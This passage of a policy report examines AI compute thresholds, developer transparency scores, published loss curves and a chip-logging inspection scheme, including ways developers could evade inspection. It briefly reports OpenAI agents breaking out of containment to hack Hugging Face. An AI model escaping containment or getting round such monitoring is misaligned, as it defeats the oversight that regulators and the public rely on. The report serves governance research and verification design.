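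Pre-training loss is another candidate. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler's narrow count also leaves out reinforcement learning.

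### How many models a threshold catches

A compute threshold is useful only if a regulator can handle the number of models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number for each threshold up to 2028. Iyngkarran Kumar was at the University of Edinburgh and did the work as a fellow at GovAI, where Sam Manning worked.

Their method starts from money and chips instead of individual models. They first project that the total compute used for AI worldwide will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from a detailed analysis of chip supply and 6.3-fold from the historical record, with the first given three times the weight. They then assign 40% of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years.

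The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold band of model size consistently received about ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 90% of all training compute, and the next band took 8.6%. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues and that the largest run each year takes between 5% and 50% of the total. They then draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out, and repeat the simulation to get a range.

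| Threshold | Public models, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year. Epoch AI also concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning tested a third option, a threshold set relative to the largest run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, it captures a median of 14 to 16 models a year, with little growth. But applying this threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, and the companies most likely to have trained it keep their figures secret.

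The number of models regulators will oversee may differ from these forecasts. It could be lower because some models will be available only in China and the AI Act may not cover image and video generators. However, companies that modify a model may acquire duties of their own, and the database behind the forecast omits many lesser-known models, so the number could also be higher. The 10^26 row is also based on the assumption that developers will keep putting most of their compute into the largest runs. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26, which is some evidence that the forecast for that threshold is too high, though it comes from a single company.

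### Whether to lower 10^26 to 10^25

According to IT之家, McCandlish supports Anthropic's recommended threshold of 10^25 partly because of recent gains from better algorithms and partly because McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. McCandlish also wants regulators to look at models' actual abilities and at how fast AI is accelerating research.

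Independent work supports the premise about algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same ones, and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about fifteen months. A regulator that lowered the threshold tenfold to track a fixed level of ability would therefore have to lower it again after a little over a year.

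Heim and Koessler listed better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold. As reasons to raise it, they listed cheaper chips, which bring smaller companies into scope, and evidence that covered models are harmless. Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover every model above some fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover the most advanced models of the day should follow the frontier. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act's threshold as the second kind, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

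McCandlish's main example is the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had broken out of containment. McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold had left the incident outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state may have meant something other than compute, since a reporting threshold can also depend on the kind of incident and the harm it did. The example would be stronger if the state had named compute as the reason.

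In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. But according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's sponsors narrowed it to models above the compute threshold in response to opponents. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to make adjustments by regulation.

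The revenue test lowers the compliance cost of Anthropic's proposal. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that a threshold of 10^25 would cover about twice as many models as 10^26 by the end of 2028, but a rule limited to large developers would exempt start-ups. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors, because its efficiency would put more of its models between the two thresholds. That is some evidence of its sincerity, although a company of its size can also afford compliance more easily than most. For a filter that triggers notification and testing, 10^25, which the EU already uses, looks like the better threshold for now.

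Lowering the threshold would not settle which computation counts toward it. Anthropic's figures include post-training, but whether to count the compute used for synthetic data and teacher models is a separate question, and a model well under 10^26 on one count could be close to it on another. California may come to rely less on a compute threshold. The recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training and deployment.

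Lower thresholds also make monitoring harder. At 35% utilisation, a developer needs about 37,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but only about 3,700 to reach 10^25. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, assumed that developers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a few thousand chips can train a capable model, governments would have to watch far more clusters, many of them in ordinary data centres.

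## What developers disclose, as scored by transparency indices

A rule about which computation counts is of little use unless someone outside the company learns the total. The simplest way is for the developer to publish it, and university researchers have tracked which developers do since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index rates AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model and how they built it. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, that other products build on. The latest edition's first author is Alexander Wan at the University of California, Berkeley, and his collaborators include Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang at Stanford, Sayash Kapoor at Princeton and Shayne Longpre at MIT.

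### How the index works

The researchers write 100 indicators. Each is a question about one piece of information, with an example of an adequate answer and notes on what counts as one. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into the model, including nine about compute. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it.

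For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two researchers separately score 13 companies on every indicator. The researchers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores before discussing the rest. They then sent each company its draft scores and allowed a week for a first reply. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after these responses, nearly a quarter of the final average, so a company's score can depend a good deal on whether it responds.

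The method of collecting information has changed with each edition. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used information that 10 companies had already made public. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers asked 19 developers to report on the indicators, and 14 did. In their reports, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

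In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled reports from public sources on six others, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. They also ran an AI agent over the same sources and checked its findings by hand. On the indicators about resources, which include compute, the agent found at most one item per company that the researchers had missed. This is some evidence that the missing compute figures are unpublished rather than overlooked.

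### The compute indicators

The second column below lists what a company must disclose to earn each point in the 2025 edition. The third is an assessment of how much that information would help someone check a training-compute figure.

| Indicator | What earns the point | Use in checking a compute figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run | Amount of compute in the final run | It is the figure to check |
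| Compute including R&D | Amount used to build the model, with experiments | Shows how much the final run leaves out |
| Development duration | Time taken by the final run | Gives a second estimate when combined with hardware |
| Hardware | Number and type of the main chips | Gives a second estimate when combined with duration |
| Compute provider | Who supplied the computing power | Identifies someone who could confirm the figure |
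| Energy | Energy spent on the final run | Rough check |
| Carbon | Carbon emitted by the final run | Very little, because it depends on the local electricity supply |
| Water | Clean water used for the final run | Very little, because it depends on the cooling system |
| Internal allocation | How the developer divides compute among its teams | None for a single model |

Scoring disclosure of final-run compute and total compute separately addresses part of the counting problem. The abandoned pre-training run in the last section's invented example would count toward the total but not the final run. A different indicator covers teacher models, and it requires a company to name the models its own model derives from but not to disclose the compute that went into them.

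A developer can earn a point without disclosing a figure. A developer that rents chips, for example, may have no energy data because the cloud company holds it. Since 2025, such a developer earns the point by saying that it lacks the data and naming the company that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the researchers generally award the point as long as the developer is clear about the obligation. These rules are fair to developers, but a count of energy points will overstate how many energy figures are public.

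### Scores from three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who supplied the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Top score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Finding on compute | All companies opaque about computational costs | Several published FLOP and hardware for the first time | Among the least disclosed topics |

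The average scores for 2024 and 2025, 58 and 40.7, are hard to compare. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones. The researchers also raised the standard for several indicators because earlier editions had given points for answers too vague to be useful, so some of the drop reflects a harder test.

The list of companies also changed, but that can't explain all of the drop, because most returning companies lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably explains part of its fall. But Anthropic also stopped sending a report and lost little, while Meta sent one and its score halved.

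The compute indicators changed less than most, so the finding that developers now disclose less about compute is more reliable than the averages. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the clearest case. In 2024 it disclosed that training its flagship model had taken 6 × 10^23 FLOP, used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and emitted between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2025 it disclosed none of these figures, although it was still one of the top three companies overall.

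The companies that disclose the most are generally not the ones a compute threshold is meant to cover. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Writer and AI21 Labs ranked next, and the three companies averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

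Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about how the developer made it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but averaged only 30. In 2024, Meta had published enough about Llama 3.1 for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two independent ways. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025.

The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report separate from the transparency index, also found a decline in disclosure, according to a summary by the privacy company Secure Privacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly stopped disclosing parameter counts and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. This removes an input from each of the two methods for estimating compute from outside.

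Epoch AI's confidence labels also work as a rough measure of disclosure, since they depend largely on how much a developer has reported.

### What a point can't show

The researchers give a company a point for publishing a figure. They do not check the figure against the company's chips or records, so a false figure in the right format would earn the same point as a true one.

Publishing several figures at least makes a careless falsehood easier to catch, because readers can check the figures against each other. AI21's 2024 numbers can be checked this way. Sastry and colleagues give 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At 35% utilisation, as for Llama 3.1, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, or roughly 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour. AI21's 6 × 10^23 FLOP would then need about 600,000 kilowatt-hours, well within the energy range it stated.

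The calculation assumes H100s, and older chips would have used more electricity. AI21 might also have derived its energy figure from its FLOP figure, in which case the two would agree even if both were wrong. Checking the figures requires a second source, such as a cloud provider's billing records or measurements from the chips.

### Why developers keep the figures private

Developers most often withhold information because of competition. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the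 important evidence it could not discuss.

One company declined to take part in the 2025 index because it did not see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said it was too busy.

Wan and colleagues' results are good evidence against the second of these, because the top three companies all sell mainly to businesses. The researchers also take the wide spread in scores as a sign that how much a company discloses depends mostly on how much priority it gives to disclosure. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little by reaching the top.

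This is a weaker answer to the competitive argument, because IBM and Writer are not racing to build the most capable model, so disclosure probably harms them less than it would harm OpenAI or Anthropic. Compute figures also reveal something about the models. Anthropic's vague statement about its 2026 models led Nesov to revise an estimate of one model's size within hours, and a competitor with better information could presumably infer more. Wan and colleagues treat the actual downsides of transparency as an open research question.

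### What the law requires

Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used in training (the number of FLOP, for example), the training time and the model's energy consumption. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A provider that does not know the model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used, in which case the energy figure does not independently check the FLOP figure.

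The public does not see this documentation, which the provider has to give to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. The provider also has to give a separate set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products, but it has to publish only a summary of its training data. A developer could therefore comply with the Act and earn none of the index's compute points.

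The index provides a little evidence of how the EU AI Act has affected public disclosure. Companies that signed the Act's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher in 2025 than those that did not, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. It was early to expect a larger effect, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, while the researchers were scoring.

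California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and each new frontier model needs a public report. The version the legislature passed in 2025 requires that report to include items such as release date, languages and intended uses, but not training compute. Neither law requires developers to publish a compute figure, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make them do so.

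### The loss curves and allocation figures of 2026

Developers rarely share pre-training loss, but in November 2026 OpenAI published it for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, who wrote the post, prefers perplexity, the same measurement on a different scale. If the average loss per token is $L$, perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

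In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes Pachocki's admission that the perplexity numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models, and described it as "responding in kind".

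The curves are most useful for following one company over time. Cotra and Denain explain that OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that this pattern is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test on its private code.

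OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the curve. Suppose one tokenizer splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and another into 1,200, and a model's total loss on the passage is 1,300 with either. The loss per token is 1.00 with the first and 1.08 with the second, so the model looks 8% worse although its ability is the same.

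Comparisons between companies are even harder. According to Kaplan's post, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Pachocki listed this as one of four weaknesses of using loss as a shared limit. The other three, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are that loss is not tied to evaluations anyone could act on, that it misses advances outside pre-training, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

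Larsen and colleagues, of the AI Futures Project, add that a company could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable. The measure's most serious weakness in practice is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3, another example of this weakness, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

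Readers can't work out training compute from a loss curve, because better algorithms also lower the loss. OpenAI would earn none of the nine compute points for publishing its curve.

Anthropic's other disclosure of 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, was published in September and covers how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic chose to measure allocation partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one sample week in July, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by KSL. For research carried out by AI, the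 share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

Both figures are percentages of an undisclosed total for a single week that Anthropic chose, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety or capability work. Outsiders can't convert the figures to FLOP or tell whether that week was typical. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems so that they can monitor such measurements. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose regular allocation reports that a third-party auditor would verify.

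## The 2023 Harvard proposal for chip logs and random inspections

In 2023 Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed a way for inspectors to check what a developer's AI chips had done. Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its chips, so a developer runs little risk by publishing a false compute figure. Under the proposal, each chip would keep a sparse log of the models trained on it, and its owner would keep records that explain the log. A registry would list who owns which chips, and inspectors would check a random sample of them. Shavit based much of the system on nuclear inspections and wanted it to withstand even government hackers.

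The system could enforce other rules besides a cap on compute. Inspectors would have evidence about a whole training run, so they could also check whether the data contained code for cyberattacks, what share of the training was reinforcement learning, or how well the model does on agreed tests. A rule could combine these, for example by setting a maximum test score for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning on programming. Shavit left the choice of rules to others.

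### What the chip logs

At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory (a weight snapshot) to storage that the owner controls. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that identifies it because nobody can practically construct a different file with the same hash. It stores the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts, and can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. An inspector who later finds the hash can demand the matching file.

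The chip has to log at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. To keep the owner from switching logging off, the chip should run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and the manufacturer should sign only versions that log. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. An owner could still go back to an old version without logging, or install the logging version just before an inspection. The chip must therefore reject older versions and attest to its firmware well before any inspection.

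Snapshots slow down training, because chips in a large run work in step and may all have to wait while one is frozen. Shavit assumed one snapshot per chip every ten days on average. In a run on 4,000 chips, that is 400 a day, or one every three and a half minutes, and a one-second wait each time would take up about 0.5% of the running time. On 100,000 chips, a snapshot would come every nine seconds and the waits would take up more than a tenth of the running time, unless many of the pauses overlapped, so very large runs would need less frequent snapshots of each chip.

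### What the owner keeps, and what the inspectors see

Inspectors cannot interpret a snapshot from one chip on its own, because it holds only a fragment of a model that may be spread over thousands of chips. They also need the training transcript, which the owner must save. The transcript contains the code and settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved during training. Repeating a training run from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, produces almost the same weights, so inspectors can use a snapshot to tie a chip to one particular training history. Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript is authentic.

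Owners would have to keep transcripts even for small runs, because without a transcript an inspector can't tell whether a fragment came from a small or large model. Each checkpoint may take up terabytes.

The owner hands over hashes and keeps the originals:

| Item | What the Verifier gets | What the owner keeps secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight snapshots | Hashes from the chips | The weights |
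| Code and settings | A hash | The code and settings |
| Training data | A list of hashes, in order | The data |
| Checkpoints | Hashes, perhaps also the distance between some pairs | The checkpoints |
| Chips | Serial numbers, and a sample to examine | Storage drives, which the owner can remove first |

The secret originals go only into a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both parties trust. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. It checks the originals against the hashes, retrains selected segments, tests whether the training run complied with the rules, and outputs a pass or a fail.

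The owner would still reveal a little more than the table suggests. The length of the list of data hashes shows roughly how much data went into the model. A Verifier could also check whether a public document was in the training data by hashing it and searching the list for that hash, unless the owner mixed a secret random value into each hash.

### The registry

Inspectors can only take a fair sample if they know about every chip. Shavit would start the count at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the size used for efficient AI training. An international consortium of governments would monitor these plants, for instance with continuous video of key machines, as nuclear inspectors do at fuel plants. Each successive holder would be responsible for the wafers, and later the chips, until they reached the final owner.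 A registry would link each chip's permanent ID to that owner and record any resale or loss.

Later proposals added detail to this part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer of a chip until it was destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also record each chip's declared use and have certified third parties audit large sites. It models its system on how Intelsat tracks satellites, but concedes that chips are harder to track because they are easy to carry and factories make millions a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips throughout their lives.

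A registry started now would be missing many chips. In the Epoch AI analysis *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *No Red Flags*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, equal to the power draw of about 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each. Fewer than 4,000 H100s at full speed could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month.

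### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors could visit the data centre, or the owner could ship the sampled chips to a neutral site. They would confirm that the serial number is the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. They would then read the log and look for signs of tampering. A single chip with an incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a run, so they need to check only enough chips to make finding one likely:

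$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}, \qquad q = \left(1 - e^{-fT_m}\right)\frac{H}{aTC}$$

- $s$ is the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period.
- $p$ is the desired probability of catching a forbidden run.
- $q$ is the probability that inspecting one chip turns up evidence of that run.
- $H$ is the compute, in FLOP, above which a run counts as large.
- $a$ is the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day.
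- $T$ is the length of the run in days.
- $C$ is the number of chips the owner has.
- $f$ is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- $T_m$ is the length of a monitoring period in days.

The derivation assumes the cheater uses as few chips as possible. One chip does $aT$ FLOP during the run, so the run needs at least $H/(aT)$ chips. Dividing this minimum by $C$ gives the chance that a randomly drawn chip took part.

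That chip must also have logged a snapshot. Snapshots occur at random at an average rate of $f$ a day, so the chance of none in $T_m$ days is $e^{-fT_m}$, and the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-fT_m}$. Multiplying this last chance by the earlier probability gives $q$.

Inspectors miss the run on one draw with probability $1-q$, and on all $s$ draws with probability $(1-q)^s$. A run that lasts $T/T_m$ monitoring periods escapes detection in all of them with probability $(1-q)^{sT/T_m}$. Requiring this probability to be at most $1-p$ and solving for $s$ gives the formula.

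One hypothetical model, which Shavit calls Chinchilla-280B, has $H$ = 9.9 × 10^24. Its owner has 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The training run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, $f$ is 0.1 and $p$ is 0.9.

1. The run needs 9.9 × 10^24 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) ≈ 3,820 chips, or 3.82% of the owner's stock.
2. The chance that a chip logged at least one snapshot in 30 days is $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95%.
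3. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.0382 × 0.95 ≈ 3.63%.
4. The required sample is log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.0363) ≈ 62 chips a month, or some 760 a year.

Shavit's table has 771. That number comes out if one replaces $\log(1-x)$ with $-x$, a good approximation when $x$ is small. The approximation also makes the formula easier to understand, because $T$ cancels out and the yearly number of inspections becomes

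$$\text{inspections per year} \approx 2.42 \times \frac{365\,aC}{H}$$

The fraction is the number of runs of size $H$ that the owner's chips could complete in a year at full speed. For 100,000 H100s that is about 318, so inspectors need roughly 2.4 chips for each run the owner could have done. The table follows this pattern, with a tenfold larger run needing a tenth of the inspections:

| Run | $H$ (FLOP) | Per year, 1,000 H100s | Per year, 100,000 H100s | Per year, 10 million H100s |
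| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

The dashes mark chip stocks too small to complete the training run within a year. Raising the required certainty from 90% to 99% doubles the number of inspections. Cutting snapshots to one per chip every hundred days nearly quadruples the number of inspections, from 62 to about 230 a month in the example.

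The formula assumes that chips run at full speed, which favours the cheater. At the 35% utilisation of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, the same training would need about 10,900 chips, and 21 inspections a month would be enough.

A cheater gains little by changing the number of chips used for a training run. With fewer chips, each random inspection is less likely to pick one of them, but the run takes longer and so faces more inspections. Shavit found that making a run even a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips raises the chance of detection.

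The guarantee covers only runs of $2H$ FLOP or more, because a snapshot from the first $H$ FLOP doesn't show that a run exceeded $H$. The owner might have stopped there. The Chinchilla-280B row therefore describes reliable detection of runs above about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. To enforce the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, an inspectorate would have to set $H$ at 5 × 10^24, which doubles the work.

### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

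To estimate how many inspectors a worldwide system would need, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run the size of Chinchilla-280B would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 employed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021.

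Shavit's estimate of 30 million chips allowed for several years of growth beyond 2023, but the world's stock has already passed it. Analysts now count the stock in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit speed with an H100's. A recent Google TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported in August from Epoch AI's data that more than 60 very large sites had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That puts the total near 44 million, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 340.

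This figure is rough, partly because some of the 60 sites were still under construction. Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and a similar error here would mean 230 to 510 inspectors, which is still an agency about the size of the IAEA.

But the estimate depends at least as much on the figure of 1,000 chips per inspector a year, which Shavit expects but has not measured. Nuclear Engineering International quotes an IAEA official as saying that the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, or roughly 50 days each if there were still about 280 of them. At 50 days a year, an inspector would have to examine 20 chips a day and check each for tampering. If a careful examination took half a day, an inspector working 200 days a year would manage 400 chips, and the system would need about 860 inspectors.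 Shavit suggested that companies volunteer for practice inspections, which would be an inexpensive way to find out how many chips an inspector can examine. Neither estimate of the number of inspectors includes the staff and chips needed to check transcripts.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications in 2024 at over 1,300 sites in 190 states, whereas AI chips are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. If inspectors sampled in proportion to these shares, they would examine about seven chips in the US for each one in China, which US officials may be reluctant to accept. Mutual access has a precedent in the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random US inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that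 the US was keeping to the same limits.

### How the scheme's limits have changed since 2023

**Smaller runs.** Shavit's system works best if the most dangerous models take the most compute. The estimate of 232 inspectors relied on this, and the table went up to a run of 10^28 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 is the worst news for the scheme so far. With 44 million H100-equivalents in the world, the staff needed depends steeply on the size of run to be caught:

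| Smallest run reliably caught | Inspections per year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 68,000 | 68 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 680,000 | 680 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.8 million | 6,800 |

So an agency of a few hundred people could still enforce a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and with some expansion 10^25, but probably nothing much lower. The number of inspections needed also grows each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold each year. If both trends held for another year, a rule aimed at a fixed ability would need eighteen times as many inspections. A rule aimed at the frontier would be easier to enforce, provided the largest runs keep growing as fast as the stock of chips.

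*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes another way to cheat, in which a developer does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses its declared chips for the large training run. To detect this, inspectors would have to look for unfamiliar methods in the transcript as well as check its total compute.

The chips that lacked the necessary security features when Shavit wrote now matter little, because chips shipped in the last two years provide a large majority of the world's computing power. But the stock of unmonitored chips has grown to tens of millions of H100-equivalents, because chips are still sold without logging firmware. Newer chips may be able to take a firmware update that adds logging, but only if their owners cooperate and someone knows where the chips are.

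Shavit's system excludes consumer gaming cards, which exchange data far more slowly than data-centre chips (64 gigabytes a second for an RTX 4090, against 900 for an H100). If developers learned to train large models on gaming cards at a tolerable cost, Shavit's fallback was to search for data centres directly or to regulate the high-capacity switches that connect chips. Curtis and Wyckoff, who reviewed the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, also worried about chips sold for other purposes, such as medical equipment, as computing gets cheaper.

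**Other workloads.** AI chips also run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such jobs from training. Owners would therefore need to exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. Exemptions have become riskier as companies have acquired more chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If a company with 2.5 million could exempt 1% of them, the 25,000 exempt chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about five days at full speed. With 100,000 chips, the 1,000 exempt ones would take almost four months. A fixed cap on the number of exempt chips would be safer than a percentage.

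Several companies could collude by each contributing a few chips to a shared run, perhaps on a government's orders. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 H100s each contribute 382 chips to the run in the worked example. Inspectors who check 62 chips a month at only one of the companies have a 20% chance of catching it. If they check 62 at each company, the chance returns to 90%. Collusion helps only if some of the owners escape inspection, so Shavit's solution is to treat all the world's chips as if they had one owner. This has become easier as ownership has become more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. However, these companies rent many of their chips to others, so they would need transcripts from their customers.

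**Physical tampering.** Hardware-security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation and its check for signed firmware. Shavit therefore wanted inspectors to examine chips in person rather than rely on remote reports. Most physical attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, and tamper-evident packaging would make the damage even harder to hide. The sampling arithmetic depends on tampering being visible, because if an owner could alter its chips' logs without leaving a mark, inspectors could examine every chip and find nothing. A state might also persuade a chipmaker to put a back door in the firmware, which inspecting the finished chip would probably not reveal.

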